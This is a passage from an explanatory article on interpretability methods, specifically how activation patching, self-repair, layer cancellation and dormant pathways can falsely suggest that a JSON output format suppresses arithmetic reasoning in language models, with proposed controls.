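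A model can also respond to negation by promoting an alternative. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that, after phrases such as "not gas", the outputs of attention in the middle layers promote words such as "solid". "Gas" can then become less likely even if no component lowers its logit. Measuring the two words' logits separately would distinguish promotion from suppression.

The closest test involving an answer format examined refusals rather than reasoning. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that removing heads that promote answer letters made Llama-3.1-8B slightly more likely to begin a refusal. They measured probabilities, so some of the change may have occurred because the letters became less probable and competed less with refusals.

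### Information that the model does not use

A model can contain the information it needs and still answer wrongly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet simple probes could read information about the count from the early and middle layers. In activation patching, the MLP blocks in the last two layers had negative scores, and heads in the last layer sometimes did too. The researchers conclude that these components suppress the right answer.

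Their results could have a simpler explanation, which is that a late MLP block always promotes "1". The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most questions, whatever the word. Such a block would lower the logit difference when the right answer was 2 or 3, making it seem to suppress the correct count, but would seem helpful when the right answer was 1. Reporting the patching scores separately for each count would show whether the block suppresses the right answer or just promotes one number. A JSON study needs the same check, in case the format makes the model favour certain numbers.

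In other cases, the information may be present without any component suppressing it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studies questions with an unstated requirement. A well-known example is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. For each of 100 scenarios, the researchers wrote a version in which the requirement applied, one in which it didn't, and one that stated it explicitly.

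They describe the problem as missing routing, meaning that the model represents the requirement but doesn't pass it on to the components that choose the answer. A probe was 94.5% accurate in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate in GPT-OSS-20B at detecting whether the requirement applied. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with the model's preference for the right answer (0.13 and 0.22). The two versions of each question also differ in wording, so the probe may partly have picked up cues that the models had no reason to use.

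The researchers then copied the residual stream at the last token from the version that stated the requirement into the version that left it implicit. They did this at the layer where the probe worked best and measured the difference in log probability between the right answer and the tempting wrong one.

| Model | Version receiving the patch | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Requirement applies | 1.40 | 7.78 |
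| | Requirement does not apply | 1.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Requirement applies | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| | Requirement does not apply | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In Qwen3-14B, the patch greatly strengthened the right answer where the requirement applied and did little harm where it didn't. A patch that simply carried the answer "drive" should have done much more harm where the requirement didn't apply. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch had almost no effect. The information may not reach the decision from that layer, or the model may need it in several layers at once, while the patch changes only one.

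These experiments add information but do not remove any heads, so they cannot rule out that a head was suppressing the requirement. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to both remove heads and add information. If a head suppresses the requirement, removing that head should improve the answer without added information. If the route is missing, removing heads should not help, but supplying the information where the model makes its decision should improve the answer.

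The same comparison would help when a model gets the baker's problem wrong in JSON. A probe might still find 19 in the residual stream, but that would not show whether a format head had blocked it or the heads that should carry it had never picked it up. The researcher could remove the suspected format heads in one run and, in another, restore the number-carrying heads' outputs from a free-text run. If only the restored outputs corrected the answer, the evidence would favour a failure to pick up the number over suppression by the heads tested.

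## How patching can suggest suppression that is not there

Patching a head shows how the altered model behaves. To infer what the head did before the patch, we have to assume that the rest of the model still works as it normally does, which is often false. Other heads may compensate for the change, or the model may enter a state that no prompt would produce. Either effect can make a head that doesn't suppress reasoning look as if it does.

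### When one head can replace another

Suppose heads A and B both carry "19" to the last token in the baker's problem, and either signal is enough for the model to answer 29. In the corrupted run, where the baker sells 17, denoising either head restores 29. But noising only one head leaves the answer at 29, because the other still carries 19.

Now suppose the model needs both heads. The clean prompt has 4 trays and 19 rolls sold, which leaves 29. The corrupted prompt has 5 trays and 17 rolls sold, which leaves 43. Head A carries the number of trays and head B the number sold. Noising either head in the clean run makes the answer wrong, but denoising either one alone in the corrupted run doesn't restore the right answer. With only A restored, for example, the model works with 4 trays and 17 rolls sold, and answers 31.

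| State of the heads | Ways to reach it | Answer if either head is enough | Answer if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean, B corrupted | Denoise A or noise B | 29 | Wrong |
| A corrupted, B clean | Denoise B or noise A | 29 | Wrong |
| Both corrupted | Noise both | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both clean | Denoise both | 29 | 29 |

Denoising A and noising B leave the two heads in the same state. The results seem to conflict only because denoising starts from a wrong answer and noising starts from a right one. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, denoising finds both heads when either is enough, and noising finds both when both are necessary.

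Noising head A can ruin the answer in free text but have no effect under JSON, even if A is working in both, because another head, B, might also carry the answer in the JSON run. A researcher who noised only A could wrongly conclude that the JSON request had switched it off. To check, the researcher can noise A and B separately and then together in the JSON run. If the answer survives each separate test but not the joint one, A was still working.

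In the second case, a JSON request might disturb both heads. Restoring either one alone from a free-text run would not correct the answer, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the number-carrying heads were fine and something later was suppressing the result. Restoring the heads in groups guards against this mistake.

### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that models can compensate for much larger losses. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer.

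After the intervention, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed.

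If removing a format head makes a reasoning head contribute more, the format head may have been suppressing it, or the reasoning head may be taking over work that the format head used to do (self-repair). The increase alone is therefore weak evidence of suppression. The final answer helps distinguish the two, because removing a suppressor should improve it, whereas self-repair is usually incomplete and leaves it somewhat worse.

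Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured repair as

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair (−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3). Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families. It was partial on average but varied widely from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. If the repair in this example were 0.7, removing the head would raise the right token's logit by 0.2, which would make a head that promotes the token look like one that suppresses it.

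Repair can also create a false difference between formats. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the preference for 29 in both free text and JSON. If nothing replaces it in free text, removing it lowers the preference by 2.0. If other heads make up 70% of the loss under JSON, removing the head lowers the preference by only 0.6. The JSON request then appears to have weakened the head, although the head contributed the same amount in both formats. A researcher can instead measure the head's direct contribution in the two unaltered runs. For a head that works mainly through later MLP blocks, it is better to compare what it attends to and what it writes.

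Some repair requires no response from other heads or MLP blocks. Before a model turns the final residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up what remains. Suppose the logit difference between 29 and 31 is 4.0, of which one head supplies 0.1. Removing that head would leave 3.9, but if the smaller divisor scales this up by 4%, the difference becomes about 4.06, slightly higher than before.

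Rushing and Nanda observed this reversal in Pythia-160M. When they set the output of a head in the last layer to zero, the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been adding to it. No attention head or MLP block comes after that head, so only the rescaling could have caused the increase. Across models, they estimate that rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. They suggest holding the divisor at its original value and avoiding zero ablation, because it changes the size of the residual stream most.

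The late MLP blocks that McGrath and colleagues saw can also mislead a patching experiment. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, 29, and a late neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The neuron seems to suppress the right answer, but it may partly cancel almost any strong prediction. For each token, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons in Pythia-160M that compensated most for the removal of one head. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of tokens.

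Since the neurons vary so much between prompts, a researcher could find one set in JSON runs and another in free text, and mistake the first for suppressors specific to JSON. Comparing how much the whole MLP block subtracts in each format is safer.

An early head may affect the answer only through a late component, or it may affect the answer directly while the late component strengthens or partly cancels its signal. Patching whole components gives the same results in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda note that path patching can distinguish them.

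### Cancellation in ordinary runs

Layers also partly cancel each other's output when nobody has intervened. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart did not oppose each other. The other two families, GPT-2 and Phi, lacked this pattern.

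Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up or down before the next layer read it, to test whether the next layer was reacting to that output. The next layer opposed a larger output more strongly and a smaller one less. It reversed some directions almost completely but strengthened others by about half. The researchers suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation directly.

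The effect was strongest on the kinds of token that are common in JSON. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers opposed each other at a line break, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Digits, brackets and colons also had among the highest counts. The count rose with context length too, by about one for every 1,000 tokens.

A JSON run could therefore show more cancellation than a free-text run even if the format did not affect the reasoning. The comparison should use the same token in both runs, such as the last token of the number, with a similar amount of text before it. The researchers also found that MLP blocks do most of the cancelling, while attention layers tend to reinforce each other. So this kind of cancellation is poor evidence that an attention head is suppressing the reasoning.

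### Activations from another format

Copying a head's output from a free-text run into a JSON run combines a signal from one format with a residual stream from the other, a combination that no prompt may ever produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models are not trained to respond coherently to such states, so their behaviour can be erratic and easy to misread.

If the patched model writes gibberish, as it did when Sandoval copied whole layers between two prompt templates, we can't tell whether the original head was doing anything important. A correct answer can also mislead, because the patch might deliver a finished "29" or disrupt the JSON so badly that the model falls back on answering freely. In either case, the correction wouldn't show that a format head had been suppressing the arithmetic.

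Two further patches help interpret the result. The first copies the head's output from another JSON run with the same quantities, to measure the effect of patching when the format stays the same. The second copies it from a free-text run on an unrelated problem. If this patch helps just as much as the original one, the improvement doesn't come from information about the baker's rolls. The researcher can also check whether the patched vector is much larger or smaller than the head's usual output under JSON, and whether the patched model still writes valid JSON.

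A successful correction can also have side effects that a general test misses. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects for steering methods that add a direction to a model's activations to make it refuse harmful requests. The paper calls these methods "activation patching", but they do not copy activations from one run into another, so the results apply here only by analogy.

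The researchers collected requests that models had wrongly answered. For each one, they wrote 19 harmful variants, which the steered model should refuse, and 10 harmless prompts with similar words or structure, which it should answer. With one method, the share of harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points. For a small Gemma model, the share fell by 22 percentage points and the MMLU score by about half a point.

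The losses sometimes followed a prompt's form instead of its topic. With another method, Llama rarely refused harmless prompts that reused the harmful words, but often refused those that kept the original structure. A format experiment could use the same design. After removing a supposed suppressor, the researcher would test the same JSON request with other tasks, such as naming a capital city, and test the same arithmetic in other formats. If the model puts numbers where cities should go, the removal has probably made it favour numbers in general.

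### When the intervention changes the mechanism

A model can also change how it uses attention in response to an intervention. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, using sums of two three-digit numbers. The model's written reasoning added one place value at a time, as in "511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the changed text, or 541, which follows from the original problem.

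At this step, the model followed the changed number only 21.1% of the time. When Kang and colleagues forced it to use attention patterns from other sums without any altered numbers, it followed the changed number 73.3% of the time. With patterns from runs that did contain an altered number, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention was not enough to produce the increase. The low rate in the original test therefore does not show that the model normally ignores its written reasoning and gets the result elsewhere.

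So the model seems to rely on the written number in ordinary runs and to shift its attention away when the number looks wrong. This fits a second experiment, in which patches in layers 5 to 19 made the model follow the changed number more often than patches in earlier or later layers did. The researchers suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency, so a patch after those layers can avoid triggering that shift. They report the full comparison for only one step of the sum, and most of the other steps that showed this pattern showed it more weakly.

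In a format experiment, a model's reaction to an inserted error could look like suppression. Suppose a researcher changes "48" to "58" in the written reasoning, and the number-carrying heads attend to the changed number less under JSON than in free text. The JSON request might be suppressing those heads, or the model might detect the error more easily in JSON, perhaps because the original quantities appear in clearly named fields.

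One control is to repeat the test with attention patterns taken from unaltered runs in the same format. Another is to change the problem to match the altered reasoning. For example, if the prompt has 5 trays and the reasoning says 60, the model has no error to detect.

### Patching one direction

When a head or MLP block carries several signals, a researcher may want to patch only one direction in its activation. This is more precise than replacing the whole vector, but it can produce an effect through a pathway that the model wasn't using. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

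Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the baker sells 19 rolls and −1 when the baker sells 17, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 in both runs, but later components would change the answer if it became 1. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Copying the whole vector from the 19-roll run into the 17-roll run has no effect, because only the unread coordinate changes.

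Now patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. To do this, the researcher measures how far each activation extends along v and adds the difference:

patched activation = (−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, which neither prompt had produced, and the answer changes. The first coordinate varies without affecting anything. The second could affect the answer but never varies without patching, and Makelov and colleagues call it a dormant pathway. The diagonal seems to carry the quantity because it combines the two.

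They found such a direction in GPT-2 while studying the name task, in an MLP layer that contributes little to the known circuit. Patching the direction still seemed to transfer information about the order of the names. They expect many similar cases, because when one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, any MLP layer between them is likely to contain a direction that appears to carry that signal.

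Patching an MLP layer between a format head and a reasoning head could easily give this impression. But the researchers also found a direction in the residual stream that actually carried the order of the names, and they consider patches there less prone to the problem.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes the term "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that has no effect on the output of later weights and patching only what is left. If the effect mostly disappears, they classify the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues show that this test can reject a correct explanation.

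One example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to the output. The units hold x, 0 and x, and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the signal, so patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of the third unit's direction has no effect on the output, because a change in that unit can cancel a change in the second. Patching only the remaining part changes the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore wrongly reject the third unit.

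Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patches in the MLP layers switched the answer to the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases, though GPT-2 gets the task right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a more sensitive measure, the change in logit difference.

The reply shows that the test is unreliable, but it doesn't remove the danger in the two-coordinate example. Wu and colleagues consider such a pathway a real and interesting fact about the network, but a pathway that stays inactive in ordinary JSON runs can't explain the model's arithmetic errors in those runs.

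A researcher who finds a "JSON direction" that weakens the reasoning should therefore also patch the whole activation and check whether the effect is similar. The researcher should then check whether the part of the direction that later components read, taken on its own, differs between ordinary JSON and free-text runs.

### Unstable scores and rival circuits

Whether a head appears to suppress reasoning can depend on how researchers score the result, and Zhang and Nanda note that there is little consensus on method. Accuracy is especially misleading when answers are close to the threshold between right and wrong. Suppose the logit difference between 29 and 31 is −0.1 under JSON and 3.0 in free text, and removing a head raises both by 0.2. The JSON answer changes from wrong to right, while the free-text answer stays right. Accuracy therefore makes the head seem harmful only under JSON, even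 though the interaction between head and format is zero when measured by logit difference.

Faithfulness scores have a different weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as an unsolved problem. Some heads consistently lower the right answer's score, so a circuit can score well just by leaving them out. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of 0 and the full model has 3.0, made up of 6.0 from helpful heads and −3.0 from harmful ones. Here are three possible circuits:

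| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All the helpful and harmful heads | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| All the helpful heads, no harmful ones | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Helpful heads that supply half of the positive effect, no harmful ones | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The first and third circuits both have a perfect score, although only the first contains suppression. KL divergence can help because it penalises deviations in either direction, though it isn't specific to the arithmetic. Reporting the helpful and harmful contributions separately would show differences that are lost in a single score.

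Several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x − x + x. Suppose three heads in the same layer write these three terms. We could say that the first head carries the signal and the second cancels the third, or that the third carries it and the second cancels the first. Both descriptions predict the same result if we remove any one of the heads. Heads in the same layer can't change each other's output, so the second head only adds a negative term to the sum and doesn't suppress either of the others.

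In real models, too, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour, as with the two separate sets of bracket heads in Pythia-6.9b. If a search finds a circuit with a suppressing head, the researcher should repeat the search with different prompts and a different selection method. If another circuit explains the behaviour just as well without that head, the researcher should then look for an intervention for which the two circuits predict different answers.

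### Rival explanations and controls

Each result in the table could come from suppression, but each also has at least one other explanation.

| Result offered as proof of suppression | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a format head raises the right answer's score | Rescaling of the final stream, or excessive self-repair | Hold the divisor and later components at their original values |
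| Removing a format head makes a reasoning head contribute more | The reasoning head is taking over lost work | Check whether the answer improves and whether the removed head was helping |
| Removing a number-carrying head matters less under JSON | Other heads replace it under JSON | Compare its output in unaltered runs, and remove the possible backups with it |
| Free-text activations correct the JSON answer | The patch supplies a finished answer or breaks the format | Patch from another JSON run and from an unrelated problem, and check the JSON |
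| A late layer cancels an earlier one under JSON | Neighbouring layers routinely cancel each other | Compare the same token in free text, with a similar amount of text before it |
| Reasoning heads attend less to an altered number under JSON | The model reacts to the inconsistency | Use attention patterns from unaltered runs, or change the problem to match |
| Patching a "JSON direction" weakens the reasoning | The patch activates a dormant pathway | Patch the whole activation and examine the direction in ordinary runs |
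| Removing a head improves accuracy only under JSON | JSON answers are closer to the threshold | Compare the changes in logit difference in both formats |
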